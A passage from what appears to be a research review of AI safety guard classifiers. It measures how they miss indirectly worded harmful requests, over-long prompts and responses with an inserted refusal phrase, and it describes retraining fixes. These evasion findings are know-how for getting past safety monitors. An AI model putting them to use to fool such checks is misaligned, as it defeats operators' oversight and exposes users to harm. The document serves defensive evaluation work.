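AUROC measures this ordering without a threshold. Alderete and colleagues calculated it for the four models with a classification head, and for the 8B model from its scores for the two label words. The table shows how far two of the four, the strongest and the weakest on the safety tests, are above or below the 8B model.

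| Test | 8B model's AUROC | Encoder, full fine-tuning | Decoder, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base test | 0.862 | +0.065 | +0.009 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.903 | −0.130 | −0.343 |
| ToxicChat | 0.951 | −0.026 | −0.116 |
| OR-Bench, harmless and unsafe | 0.994 | −0.076 | −0.341 |
| Forum jailbreak collection | 0.807 | +0.015 | +0.013 |

The LoRA decoder's AUROC on WildJailbreak is only about 0.56, while random ranking would give 0.5. The trained models match the 8B model on the forum collection, but this is weak evidence of transfer because that collection overlaps with the Aegis training data and its labels mark jailbreak templates.

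A model with a lower AUROC can still do better at some thresholds, because two ROC curves can cross. The researchers therefore also set each model's threshold to match the recall of the 8B model's verdicts on each dataset. The fully fine-tuned encoder, the best of the four, then flagged 20% of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak, compared with 5% for the 8B model. On OR-Bench, it flagged 30% of the harmless prompts, compared with less than 3% for the 8B model.

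ToxicChat is again the exception. At equal recall, the encoder flagged 4.4% of the harmless prompts and the 8B model flagged 6.9%, but these figures count the 8B model's unreadable answers as errors. With those answers excluded, the encoder flagged 6.4% and the 8B model 3.9%.

These results cover only the models with a classification head. For the decoders that generate their verdict as a word, the study recorded only that word, not a score, so it is unknown whether a different threshold would help them.

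### Other explanations for the gap

The 8B model is about twenty times larger than the trained models and belongs to a different model family. The test prompts may also have been in its pretraining data, since the datasets were already public. Its size or earlier exposure to the prompts could explain some of its lead, and the study's results cannot separate these effects from the effect of fine-tuning the smaller models on one dataset. Fine-tuning the 8B model on Aegis 2.0 and repeating the tests would help separate them. If the model then began to flag harmless OR-Bench prompts, the training data would be the likely cause.

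In pilot tests, changing the wording of the 8B model's instructions shifted balanced accuracy and the false positive rate by less than 2 points, far less than the gaps on WildJailbreak and OR-Bench.

The decoders that write a verdict read only the first 128 tokens of a prompt, and 81.3% of WildJailbreak's adversarial unsafe prompts are longer than that. These models may have missed some prompts because the unsafe part was cut off. This makes it unfair to compare them with the models that have a head, which read 256 tokens. Only 18.9% of the same prompts exceed that limit.

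Cutting off long prompts cannot explain the main results, however. The 8B model received at most 211 tokens, fewer than the models with a head, and still did better on WildJailbreak. No OR-Bench prompt exceeds 128 tokens, so every model received those prompts in full.

### Prompts longer than the classifier's window

Truncating prompts can matter far more in use than it did in this study. A classifier reads only a limited number of tokens, called its window, and text beyond the window does not affect the score. Unless the operator also shortens the prompt for the main model, that model receives text that the classifier has not checked.

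A limit of 256 tokens truncates 3.8% of ToxicChat prompts but 44.4% of those in the forum collection. Neves and colleagues note that many guard models accept at most 512 tokens, while the models they protect accept much longer inputs. They also cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues (2026) in which one type of long input got past Llama Prompt Guard 2 every time.

An operator can run the classifier on each part of a long prompt. This takes more computation and gives a harmless prompt more chances of a false alarm. It also fails when no part looks unsafe by itself. Mistral AI says it is still working on longer documents for Shieldstral. Most datasets consist mainly of short prompts, so a test should report recall separately for each range of lengths.

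### Ten guard models on public and new prompts

Released guard models are often much larger than the 400M models, but their accuracy can still fall sharply on new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten released models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young concludes that guard models should be judged mainly on how well they generalise.

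Part of each drop in accuracy comes from the mix of prompts. About 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A model that passes almost everything gets the harmless prompts right, so its accuracy falls when they make up a smaller share of the test, even if it catches unsafe prompts just as often.

Recall avoids this problem, and it can be estimated from Young's totals. The new set contains 135 unsafe and 10 harmless prompts. Young does not report how many of the 10 harmless prompts each model classified as safe, so the last column gives recall as a range.

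| Guard model | Accuracy, public, % | Accuracy, new, % | Recall, public, % | Recall, new, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | about 90 | 29–36 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | about 84 | 37–44 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | about 82 | 43–50 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | about 50 | 46–53 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | about 22 | 19–27 |

Llama Guard's accuracy falls by 26 points while its recall hardly changes. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's recall also hardly changes, but it started from a low score and flagged only about half of the unsafe prompts in either set, so its small drop doesn't show unusual robustness. The decline is real and large for the three models with the best public scores, whose recall falls by at least 30 points.

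The new prompts are a weak basis for exact figures. With only 145 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points. A single author also ran the study and chose prompts that seemed likely to get through. Young reports that annotators agreed closely on the labels, but some of the published examples are questions people could ask for ordinary reasons. Another operator might label them safe and count the models' answers as correct.

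The public labels are also debatable. Of the 800 unsafe public prompts, 700 come from two jailbreak collections, which may include templates without any harmful request. Such templates may be one reason for Llama Guard's low recall.

Measured recall also depends on how the test treats answers without a readable verdict. Young reports that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B flagged half of the unsafe prompts and labelled 12.5% safe. The remaining answers, more than a third, evidently contained no readable verdict. In 11.1% of all cases this model replied to the prompt instead of labelling it, as Nvidia's Nemotron-Safety-8B did in 13.6%. An operator who blocks every prompt without a readable verdict would have much higher recall than the test suggests, but also more false alarms. A classification head, or a score computed from two label tokens, avoids the problem because it always gives a verdict.

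### Contaminated benchmarks

Young suspects that some models did well on the public prompts because their training data included those prompts. This kind of leakage is called contamination when the test is a public benchmark.

Public test prompts can enter a guard model's training data in at least one documented way. Most of the jailbreak prompts in Young's public set come from the forum collection that overlaps with Aegis 2.0, so a guard model trained on Aegis has already seen some of them. But the comparison does not prove contamination, as Young acknowledges. The new prompts also differ in kind from the public ones, so a model that had never seen any of the public ones could still classify them more accurately. A better test would use new prompts that match the public ones in style and difficulty. Lower scores on those would point to memorisation, while similar scores would suggest that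 the type of prompt caused the original gap.

Qwen3Guard's accuracy stayed between 85.8% and 86.8% when Young changed the template around the prompts, which Young interprets as a sign of semantic understanding. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the model's low recall on the new prompts. A model's accuracy can be unaffected by the template and still depend on familiar features of the prompts themselves.

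Neves and colleagues report that protectai-v2, a third-party detector with 184 million weights, had an F1 of 1.000 on their own set of 50 synthetic prompts. Its F1 fell to 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. They present this as evidence of memorisation, and say the synthetic prompts may repeat publicly known attacks.

The detector flagged none of the harmful requests and about 1% of the harmless ones. This may be because JailbreakBench consists largely of plainly worded requests. A detector built to recognise attempts to override a model's instructions would let them through even if it hadn't memorised anything. The paper also describes 0.000 as the best F1 at any threshold, which can't be right, because a threshold low enough to flag every prompt would give 0.667 on this set.

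The F1 of GuardNet, the team's own detector, fell from 0.92 on the 50 synthetic prompts to 0.714 on JailbreakBench, only slightly better than flagging everything. It flagged 53% of the harmless requests in JailbreakBench. The developers had tried out thresholds on the same 50 synthetic prompts, so the 0.92 was too high to begin with.

### Other languages

Most of the training data in these studies is in English. Astroware AI reports in *HaloGuard 1.0* that its early classifiers missed far more harmful prompts in translation than in English, but it gives no exact rates. The company first tried to fix this by adding translations of only the harmful prompts. In the new training data, text in a non-Latin script was nearly always labeled "unsafe", so the classifier flagged harmless Chinese sentences, including one about nice weather, with almost complete confidence.

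The developers then translated unsafe prompts and their safe counterparts into 46 languages, so that language no longer predicted the label. A language test also needs both kinds of prompt, because a classifier that flagged everything in Chinese would have perfect recall on a test with only unsafe Chinese prompts.

Translation also introduces errors. Astroware AI found that translation models turned slang into formal prose and sometimes refused to translate a harmful prompt. One refusal in Swahili passed an English keyword check and entered the data as if it were a translation. One model's output in Yoruba was often repetitive and unusable. People who speak the language therefore need to check a translated test set, and it may still be easier to classify than real traffic because real users write less formally. Mistral AI lists multilingual coverage as an area where Shieldstral needs more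 work, which fits its low score on RTP-LX.

### Small models that transfer well

Other results suggest that small classifiers can handle unfamiliar prompts. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that its 0.8B model averages an F1 of 90.9% on seven prompt benchmarks, missing 9.5% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagging 4.3% of safe ones. The 4B model reaches an F1 of 92.0%. These are the developer's own figures, and four of the seven benchmarks (WildGuard, both versions of Aegis, and ToxicChat) share a source with the training data. High scores on those four are closer to results on test data that resembles the training data.

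Varied training data may explain some of this success. Neves and colleagues found that an early version of GuardNet had an F1 of 0.46 on an unseen dataset. After they added training data from more sources, without changing the network, its F1 rose to 0.87.

*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that small models can learn to transfer to unfamiliar kinds of input. It starts from the 0.6B version of Qwen3Guard, which classifies prompts and responses but does badly on other inputs, such as logs of an AI agent's actions. It presents each of 1,000 cases from public safety datasets in several forms, including a prompt, a conversation and an agent's log. The training loss was lower when the model produced similar internal vectors for different forms of the same case.

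The retrained model gained 45 F1 points on average across three benchmarks with unfamiliar input formats. On ordinary prompt and response tests, its F1 changed by only 0.35 points on average. The small backbone therefore had enough capacity to learn the new formats from 1,000 cases. The training set did contain agent logs, but their layout differed from that of the logs in the benchmark. None of the three benchmarks tests plain prompts with unfamiliar wording.

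## Why the misses gather in indirectly worded prompts

The classifiers in the previous section did worse on new datasets, but those datasets differed from the training data in topic, length, style and labelling at once. To find the cause of the misses, researchers have to change one property of a prompt and keep the rest the same. Experiments of this kind from 2026 point to explicitness, or how directly a prompt states its aim, whatever that aim is.

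### Shortcut learning

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what makes a prompt unsafe. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but it did no better than guessing when position no longer matched the label, because it had learned where the shapes were rather than what they looked like.

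At least three rules fit those training pictures: the shape, the position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three work on any test with the same layout, so no such test can show which rule the network learned. A base test for a safety classifier has the same weakness. More data from the same source rarely helps, because it usually contains the same correlations. Training doesn't correct the problem either, because a network learns little from examples it already scores correctly.

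Prompt-safety data contains simple features that predict the label. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, trained a classifier that uses only the frequencies of words and word pairs. Its AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out prompts from the same sources as its training data, but 0.75 on prompts reworded so that they superficially suggested the opposite label. A classifier can therefore score almost perfectly on prompts from familiar sources without identifying what they ask for.

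This result proves only that a shortcut is available, not that guard models use it. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) makes the same distinction for classifiers that check the actions of AI agents. To test whether a model uses a shortcut, a researcher can edit the suspected feature and see whether the verdict changes, but the edit must keep the information that makes the input safe or unsafe. A test of explicitness would therefore change how explicitly a request is worded while keeping its intent the same.

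### The same requests at three levels of explicitness

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) ran this experiment on 647 harmful requests from three public collections, including Aegis 2.0. Each request has an indirect version that implies the aim, a direct version that states it plainly, and a blunt version that states it with nothing softened. One of the three is the original, and a language model wrote the other two.

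Two language models, one of which had also written the versions, checked that the intent stayed the same and rated explicitness from 1 to 10. The average ratings were 3.3 for the indirect versions, 6.2 for the direct ones and 9.1 for the blunt ones. Two human annotators then checked 100 of the requests. They found the intent unchanged in 97% and 100% of cases, and picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. They ranked all three versions in the intended order in only 38% and 33% of cases, mostly because they often judged the direct version more explicit than the blunt one. Comparisons between the indirect version and the other two are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between direct and blunt.

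Karne set each guard's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and used the same threshold at every level.

| Guard model | Indirect, % flagged | Direct, % flagged | Blunt, % flagged | AUROC, indirect | AUROC, blunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 15 | 77 | 94 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 40 | 89 | 99 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
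| WildGuard (7B) | 54 | 88 | 99 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 59 | 74 | 76 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

The three smaller guards can detect these harms, since they flag nearly all the blunt requests, but they miss 46% to 85% of the same requests when the wording is indirect. The largest guard, which reasons over a written policy before giving a verdict, depends least on explicit wording but also flags the fewest blunt requests. Its figures are less precise than the others because nearly all its scores for unsafe prompts are so close to 1 that rounding noise determines some verdicts, and its verdicts on 17% to 25% of the requests varied between runs. Karne used the majority verdict from three runs.

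Differences in length can't explain the pattern. If guards missed prompts because they were longer, they would flag the direct versions most often, since those have a median of 20 tokens, compared with 32 for the blunt versions and 46 for the indirect ones. The language model's writing style is another possible cause, because the model wrote 633 of the 647 indirect versions. But it also wrote 312 of the blunt ones, and Qwen3Guard and WildGuard flagged 99% of all blunt requests.

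Indirect wording also lowers the scores of harmless prompts. On 2,000 harmless WildChat prompts, Qwen3Guard's false positive rate fell from 1.4% to 0.6% when the prompts were worded indirectly, and Llama Guard 3's fell from 1.9% to 0.5%. These changes involve few prompts, but both decreases are consistent with a guard that raises the score for explicit wording itself.

However, the guards do not react to alarming words alone. Karne also tested them on 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a benchmark whose questions contain words such as "kill". At the same thresholds, the four guards flagged between 0% and 4% of these prompts. A guard that relied only on vocabulary would have flagged far more. The guards therefore seem to respond to both the content of a request and how explicitly it is worded. A harmful request scores well above the threshold when worded bluntly but often scores below it when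 worded indirectly, like the indirect prompt in the two-feature example.

### Independent evidence from other rewordings

Mishra and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on 2,248 reworded prompts, most of them from existing benchmarks. The rewording gave the harmful prompts, for example, a different style or a justification for the request, and added violent or criminal-sounding words to some harmless ones. Llama Guard's AUROC was 1.000 on ordinary held-out prompts and 0.811 on the reworded ones. At a false positive rate of about 4.5%, it caught roughly 40% of the reworded harmful prompts.

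These rewordings change more than how explicit the prompts are, and the drop in AUROC reflects both lower scores for harmful prompts and higher scores for harmless ones, so the study provides weaker evidence about the precise cause than Karne's does. It still shows that Llama Guard's failure is not limited to one language model's rewrites.

### How AUROC stays high while recall falls

WildGuard has an AUROC of 0.96 on indirect requests but flags only 54% of them at a 1% false positive rate. The AUROC is the probability that a random indirect request scores higher than a random ordinary prompt, but to be flagged at that rate, a request has to score higher than 99% of ordinary prompts.

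Suppose half of the unsafe prompts score higher than every ordinary prompt, and the other half each score higher than 92% of them. The AUROC is then

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.92 = 0.96

At a 1% false positive rate, the classifier flags only the first half, so its recall is 50%. WildGuard's results are close to those in this example. The requests it misses score higher than about 92% of ordinary prompts on average, but a request must score higher than about 99% of them to be flagged.

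An 8% false positive rate is too high for an operator whose filter checks a million ordinary prompts a day. The AUROC averages over all false positive rates, including many that no operator would accept. It still shows whether a classifier has some information about harm, and this classifier does.

### Requests that the main model would answer

A miss matters most when the main model goes on to answer the request, so Karne sent each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, a chat model from Google. A request counted as answered if at least one reply gave the harmful help. Gemma answered 340 of the 647 requests in indirect wording, 71 in direct wording and 12 in blunt wording.

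The guards catch a smaller share of the unsafe requests that Gemma answers than of those it refuses. The table gives their recall at the indirect level for the 307 requests that Gemma refused and the 340 that it answered. The last column shows how many of the 344 requests that Gemma refused in blunt wording but answered in softer wording went unflagged in a version that Gemma answered.

| Guard model | Recall, refused | Recall, answered | Missed, of 344 |
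|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.55 | 0.26 | 245 |
| WildGuard | 0.63 | 0.47 | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.63 | 0.55 | 153 |

Llama Guard 3 catches 94% of the blunt requests but only about 4% of the indirect ones that Gemma would answer. Its recall would be high on a benchmark made up mostly of blunt requests, largely because it would catch prompts that Gemma would have refused anyway.

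To test whether Gemma was right to answer the indirect requests because they were milder, Karne had two automated graders judge the answers against the original request. Both graders rated at least one answer harmful for 297 of the 344 requests (86%). Human annotators looked at 200 of the answers and rated nearly all of them harmful.

Estimates of recall depend heavily on how "answered" is defined. Mishra and colleagues counted every reply without a standard refusal phrase as an answer, and found that Llama Guard 3 caught only 19% of the harmful prompts answered. But when they audited 135 of these replies, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised replies, or refusals in unusual words. The 19% is therefore a poor estimate of recall on dangerous requests. Karne's labels are stricter. Human annotators agreed with nearly all of his judge's refusal labels, and most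 of their disagreements with the judge were over answers it had missed.

A guard's recall on answered requests also depends on the main model, so an operator has to measure it for the guard and main model together. Karne repeated the test with Qwen3-32B, which answered 482 of the indirect requests. With Qwen3-32B, Llama Guard 3 was 3.4 times as likely to catch a refused request as an answered one, compared with 6.4 times with Gemma. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the difference between refused and answered requests disappeared at the indirect level but remained at the others. Still, the best guard missed 195 of the 470 requests that Qwen3-32B answered only when they were worded more softly.

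The comparison of answered and refused requests is weaker evidence about the cause than the flag rates, because the two groups contain different requests. Gemma might refuse the more serious requests, and the guards might flag those more often too. Karne checked this by dividing the requests into eight categories of harm. In every category, the guards' average recall was higher on refused requests than on answered ones, by a factor of 1.13 to 1.88. Severity can still vary within a category, so the check makes severity a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

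### Why the guard and the main model fail together

The same changes in wording affect both the main model and the guard, even though they are separate networks. Karne measured this with a "harm direction", the difference between a model's average internal vector for harmful prompts and its average for harmless ones. A prompt's position along this direction shows how strongly the model represents it as harmful. He expressed positions in standard deviations of the ordinary prompts.

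Gemma answered 344 of the requests only in softer wording. For these requests, the position fell by 3.8 standard deviations in Gemma and 2.1 in Qwen3Guard between the blunt version and the softest version Gemma answered. Indirect wording thus makes Gemma less likely to refuse and Qwen3Guard less likely to flag the request.

A regression by Mishra and colleagues supports the idea of a common cause. Among prompts with the same harm label and a similar refusal rate across other models, a Llama Guard score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 1.9 times the odds that the main model refused. Llama Guard has no access to the main model, so both must be responding to something in the text.

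Probes on the main model's internal vectors also miss indirectly worded requests. Karne trained two probes on Gemma, and they caught 21% and 22% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered, fewer than any text guard except Llama Guard 3. Indirect wording has already shifted the vectors a probe uses, which also limits what an operator gains by adding a probe to a text guard.

### The steering test

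The results so far show that scores change with wording, but any rewrite changes many words at once. Karne therefore left the text alone and changed the vectors inside Qwen3Guard, a method called steering.

For half of the requests, he calculated how the vectors in eight of the guard's layers changed on average from the indirect version to the blunt one. This average change gives a direction e and a typical length s for each layer. He then took indirect requests from the other half, all of which Gemma would answer, and replaced the vector h of every prompt token in those layers with

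h + αse

Setting α to 1 moves a request as far as the average difference between indirect and blunt wording. If the guard classified requests by intent alone, this change should have little effect on its verdict.

Because a large enough change in any direction might disturb the network and alter its verdicts, Karne repeated the test with random directions of the same length. He also tried two other versions of the explicitness direction, one with the part along the guard's harm direction removed and one calculated from 450 harmless prompts, each written in indirect, direct and blunt wording.

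| Strength of the push, α | Explicitness direction, % flagged | Harm part removed, % flagged | From harmless prompts, % flagged | Random direction, % flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 0.2 | 57 | 40 | 47 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 91 | 57 | 70 | 28 |
| 1 | 100 | 85 | 96 | 26 |

With the push at full strength, the guard flags every one of these requests, although their wording is unchanged. Random pushes have almost no effect. The direction from harmless prompts is the most informative control, because a blunt rewrite of a harmful request might make the harm clearer as well as the wording more explicit. Harmless prompts contain no harm to make clearer, yet their direction raises the flag rate to 96%.

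This is good evidence that explicitness influences Qwen3Guard's verdict, though Karne says the test is consistent with his other results and does not prove them. A model can represent harm along several directions, so removing one does not remove all information about harm. Karne also pushed only unsafe requests, so the test does not show whether the same push would make the guard flag harmless prompts. If it made the guard flag most of them, explicitness alone would be enough for a flag, which would be hard to reconcile with the low false positive rates on XSTest.

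Karne steered only one guard, with one kind of intervention. All his requests are single messages in English, so the results may not apply to longer conversations or other languages. The language model also refused to rewrite 29 requests, mostly about biological harms, and Karne left them out. The finding also doesn't cover misses on requests that are harmful because of the claim they contain rather than their wording, since nobody can soften those requests without changing the intent.

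### A shortcut in guards that read responses

None of these experiments links the effect of explicitness to particular training data. For guards that classify a model's responses, *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shortcut with a much clearer origin. WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train WildGuard, contains 21,286 responses to harmful prompts. Of these, 10,651 are refusals, all labelled "unharmful". In GR-Train, the dataset used to train GuardReasoner, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled "harmful".

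This pattern probably comes from how developers collect responses. They often get harmless responses from models with safety training, which refuse harmful prompts, and harmful responses from models without it. Each refusal may be labeled correctly, but the data contains almost no responses that use refusal language and still give harmful help. A guard can therefore learn to treat refusal language as a sign that a response is harmless.

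To test for the shortcut, Feng and colleagues inserted a short refusal phrase into harmful responses and left the rest unchanged. They tried three refusal phrases and, as a control, three sentences that were not refusals. The table shows the share of harmful responses for which at least one of the three insertions at the start changed the verdict from harmful to harmless.

| Guard model | Refusal phrase, % | Control sentence, % |
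|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7B) | 37.7 | 0.7 |
| GuardReasoner (1B) | 21.7 | 5.0 |
| GuardReasoner (8B) | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 (8B), trained on Aegis 2.0 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning (4B), trained on data derived from Aegis 2.0 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

More complete refusals had stronger effects on WildGuard, and a fragment that expressed no refusal had no effect. The two guards trained on Aegis 2.0 data reacted barely more to refusal phrases than to the control sentences. Aegis 2.0 includes extra safe responses that redirect the user or explain the harm as well as refusing, so refusal language is a less reliable sign of the "harmless" label. The comparison fits the audit well, but it doesn't prove that the data made the difference, because these guards also differ from the others in their pretrained models and training methods.

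Feng and colleagues weakened the shortcut without retraining the guards. In each of seven guards, they switched off the attention and feed-forward components most responsible for it, which made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the guard's components. The average rate of changed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while F1 on the unmodified responses fell by 0.3 points. The guards also remained about as good at recognising real refusals.

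Passing a test for one shortcut is little evidence that a guard resists others. WildGuard did best of the three smaller guards on indirect requests but had by far the highest rate of changed verdicts when a refusal phrase was added to the start of a response. Llama Guard 3 did worst on indirect requests, yet adding a refusal phrase changed only 6.4% of verdicts for its 8B version.

### Label noise

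Wrong labels are another possible cause of misses. When Zaratiana and colleagues reviewed the prompts that GLiGuard missed, they found some that put a harmful request inside a long fictional story or expressed it without any harmful keywords. But a substantial share of the missed prompts had labels that were open to dispute. Some of these were snippets of conversations that nobody could judge without the surrounding messages.

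Wrong test labels can't explain why Karne's flag rates differ between the three versions of a request, because all three have the same label. Three guards also flag 94% to 99% of the blunt versions, which suggests that few of the labels are wrong by the guards' standards.

Noise in the training data is harder to dismiss, and Jeon and colleagues think it limited their own classifiers. Randomly scattered errors would not by themselves make the guard miss indirect prompts more often than blunt ones. But if annotators mislabelled unsafe requests as safe more often when the wording was indirect, the guard would learn to rely on explicit wording. Label noise would then be a cause of the shortcut rather than a competing explanation. To check for this, a developer could have annotators relabel a sample of indirect prompts from the training data after seeing a blunt version of each.

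### Model capacity

A small model might lack the capacity to recognise the intent behind indirect wording, and two studies offer some evidence that size matters. Feng and colleagues compared smaller and larger versions of three guards, and the smaller versions changed their verdicts after a refusal phrase more often, by an average of 6 to 7 percentage points. In Karne's study, the 120B guard had the highest recall on indirect requests.

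However, it led WildGuard by only 5 points, despite having about 17 times as many weights. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard are the same size, but one flagged 15% of the indirect requests and the other flagged 40%, so training must account for much of that difference. After Karne retrained Qwen3Guard, it caught most of the indirect requests in a held-out test with the same 8 billion weights, which is the most direct evidence that a lack of capacity doesn't explain the misses. Karne tested no text guard below 7 billion weights, so this may not hold for much smaller classifiers, such as the 400M models that Alderete and colleagues trained.

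### The threshold

The 1% false positive rate in Karne's tests is strict, and a lower threshold catches more unsafe prompts. Gemma answered 344 requests only when they were worded more softly. The table shows how many of those still got past each guard.

| Guard model | 0.1% false positives | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 338 | 321 | 294 | 272 |
| Qwen3Guard | 344 | 245 | 103 | 85 |
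| WildGuard | 298 | 177 | 80 | 39 |

The threshold greatly affects how many requests WildGuard and Qwen3Guard miss. But the 10% setting would falsely flag one in ten ordinary prompts, and Llama Guard 3 would still miss 79% of these requests. Counting Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe increases its misses from 245 to 290 when the threshold is reset to 1% false positives.

Lowering the threshold does not remove the bias either. At every setting from 0.1% to 10%, every guard caught a larger share of the indirect requests that Gemma refused than of those it answered. When Karne set the thresholds on ordinary prompts from a different collection of conversations, the difference grew for every guard.

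## Retraining on the missed prompts without creating new errors

A developer who knows which unsafe prompts a classifier misses can add them to the training data and retrain. By retraining Qwen3Guard, Karne raised its recall on indirectly worded unsafe requests from 24% to 98%, but the retrained guard then flagged 16% of harmless prompts with indirect wording. Whether retraining creates such errors depends largely on which harmless prompts the developer adds along with the unsafe ones.

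### The procedure

1. Collect the misses. The developer labels a sample of prompts that the filter passed and sends the unsafe ones to the main model. Requests that the main model answers come first. Karne puts the cost of this check at a few thousand sampled replies and an automated judge.
2. Group the misses by cause, since only some causes call for new training data.
3. Set some of the missed requests aside for testing before writing any new data.
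4. For each remaining cause, write new training prompts, both safe and unsafe.
5. Retrain with several seeds. It is safer to start from the original guard with all the data collected so far than to stack one LoRA correction on another, because repeated corrections made RoBERTa forget earlier tasks.
6. Reset the threshold on ordinary prompts, because retraining shifts the scores of all prompts.
7. Repeat every earlier test, including the tests on harmless prompts.

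| Cause of the miss | What to change |
|---|---|
| The test label is wrong | The label |
| The policy doesn't settle the case | The policy, then the labels that depend on it |
| The unsafe part lies beyond the classifier's window | The way the system splits long prompts |
| The score is just below the threshold | Possibly only the threshold |
| The topic or language is rare in the training data | Add safe and unsafe prompts on that topic or in that language |
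| The wording is indirect | Add the same requests in several wordings, and harmless prompts in those wordings too |

Astroware AI used a similar routine to review its guard model's errors. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, reviewers sorted 1,420 errors into real errors, wrong benchmark labels and cases that the company's policy leaves ambiguous. Only the real errors were suitable for training.

In the third step, all wordings of a request must stay on the same side of the split. Astroware AI keeps everything derived from one base prompt together, including its safe counterpart, disguised versions and translations. Karne also divided his data by request, then removed near-copies of his training text from the outside benchmarks, including 313 of 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts.

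### How Karne retrained Qwen3Guard

Karne used 450 of his 647 harmful requests for training and 197 for testing. His main measure is recall on the 105 test requests that Gemma answers when they are worded indirectly. He trained each version of the guard with LoRA for one pass over the data, using three seeds. He then reset its threshold to flag 1% of the 10,000 ordinary WildChat prompts.

The versions differ in their training data, but each has equal numbers of harmful and harmless rows. One version uses the 450 requests in their original wording, which is almost always direct or blunt. Another uses all three wordings of each request. Karne included each original request three times in the first version so that both have 2,700 rows and 338 training steps, and extra training can't explain the difference between them.

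The table gives averages over the three seeds. The outside tests are 24 sets of harmful prompts, and the last column covers the five sets that use persuasion, such as an appeal to authority.

| Training data | Answered indirect requests caught, % | Indirect harmless prompts flagged, % | XSTest prompts flagged, % | Recall, outside tests, % | Recall, persuasion, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched guard) | 24 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 44 | 8 |
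| Original wordings | 42 | 0.2 | 13.7 | 46 | 12 |
| Original wordings, OR-Bench | 4 | 0.0 | 9.6 | 33 | 0 |
| Three wordings of harmful requests | 98 | 16.1 | 11.2 | 64 | 58 |
| Three wordings of harmful and harmless requests | 89 | 1.1 | 9.4 | 55 | 36 |
| Three wordings of both, OR-Bench | 91 | 2.1 | 8.3 | 44 | 4 |
| Three wordings of both, harmless requests with harm words, distillation | 88 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 52 | 23 |

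Of the 24 outside tests, 21 are versions of one benchmark, SORRY-Bench, rewritten in other styles, languages or ciphers. The average therefore mostly measures how well the guard handles different forms of the same requests.

### Adding harmful requests

Training on the original wordings raised recall on the answered indirect requests from 24% to 42%. It also lowered recall on three outside sets of real and adversarial prompts from 68% to 57%, and raised false alarms on XSTest, the set of harmless questions with words such as "kill", from 0.4% to 13.7%. The harmless training prompts were ordinary WildChat prompts, which almost never contain such words, so in this data a violent word alone was good evidence that a prompt was unsafe.

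With all three wordings, the guard caught 98% of the answered indirect requests. It also caught all 88 test requests that Gemma refused in blunt wording but answered in softer wording. Recall on the outside tests rose by 20 points, so the guard had not simply memorised the training requests.

The retrained guard wrongly flagged 16.1% of harmless prompts that were worded indirectly, but only 0.7% of the same prompts in their original wording. Indirect wording had appeared almost only in unsafe training prompts, so the guard learned to treat it as a sign of harm. Before retraining, indirect wording had lowered a prompt's score. A developer who checked for false alarms only on ordinary prompts would have concluded that retraining had made the guard more accurate.

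### Rewording the harmless prompts too

Karne next replaced the ordinary harmless prompts with 450 WildChat prompts, each in indirect, direct and blunt wording. False alarms on indirect harmless prompts fell to 1.1%. Recall on the answered requests fell from 98% to a still high 89%, and some of the earlier recall had probably come from flagging indirect wording itself. Recall on persuasion prompts also fell, from 58% to 36%, but stayed far above the untouched guard's 8%.

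The same language model reworded the training and test requests. In this version, its style appears in both safe and unsafe prompts, so the guard could not do well just by recognising that style. The guard could still use the topic, since the harmful requests come from safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from everyday chats. This may be why it still flagged 9.4% of the XSTest prompts.

### Hard negatives

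Hard negatives are safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and developers add them to reduce false alarms. Karne added 1,350 harmless prompts from OR-Bench. When these were combined with the original wordings, recall on the answered indirect requests fell to 4%, compared with 24% for the guard before retraining. The guard caught none of the persuasion prompts, and false alarms on XSTest fell only from 13.7% to 9.6%.

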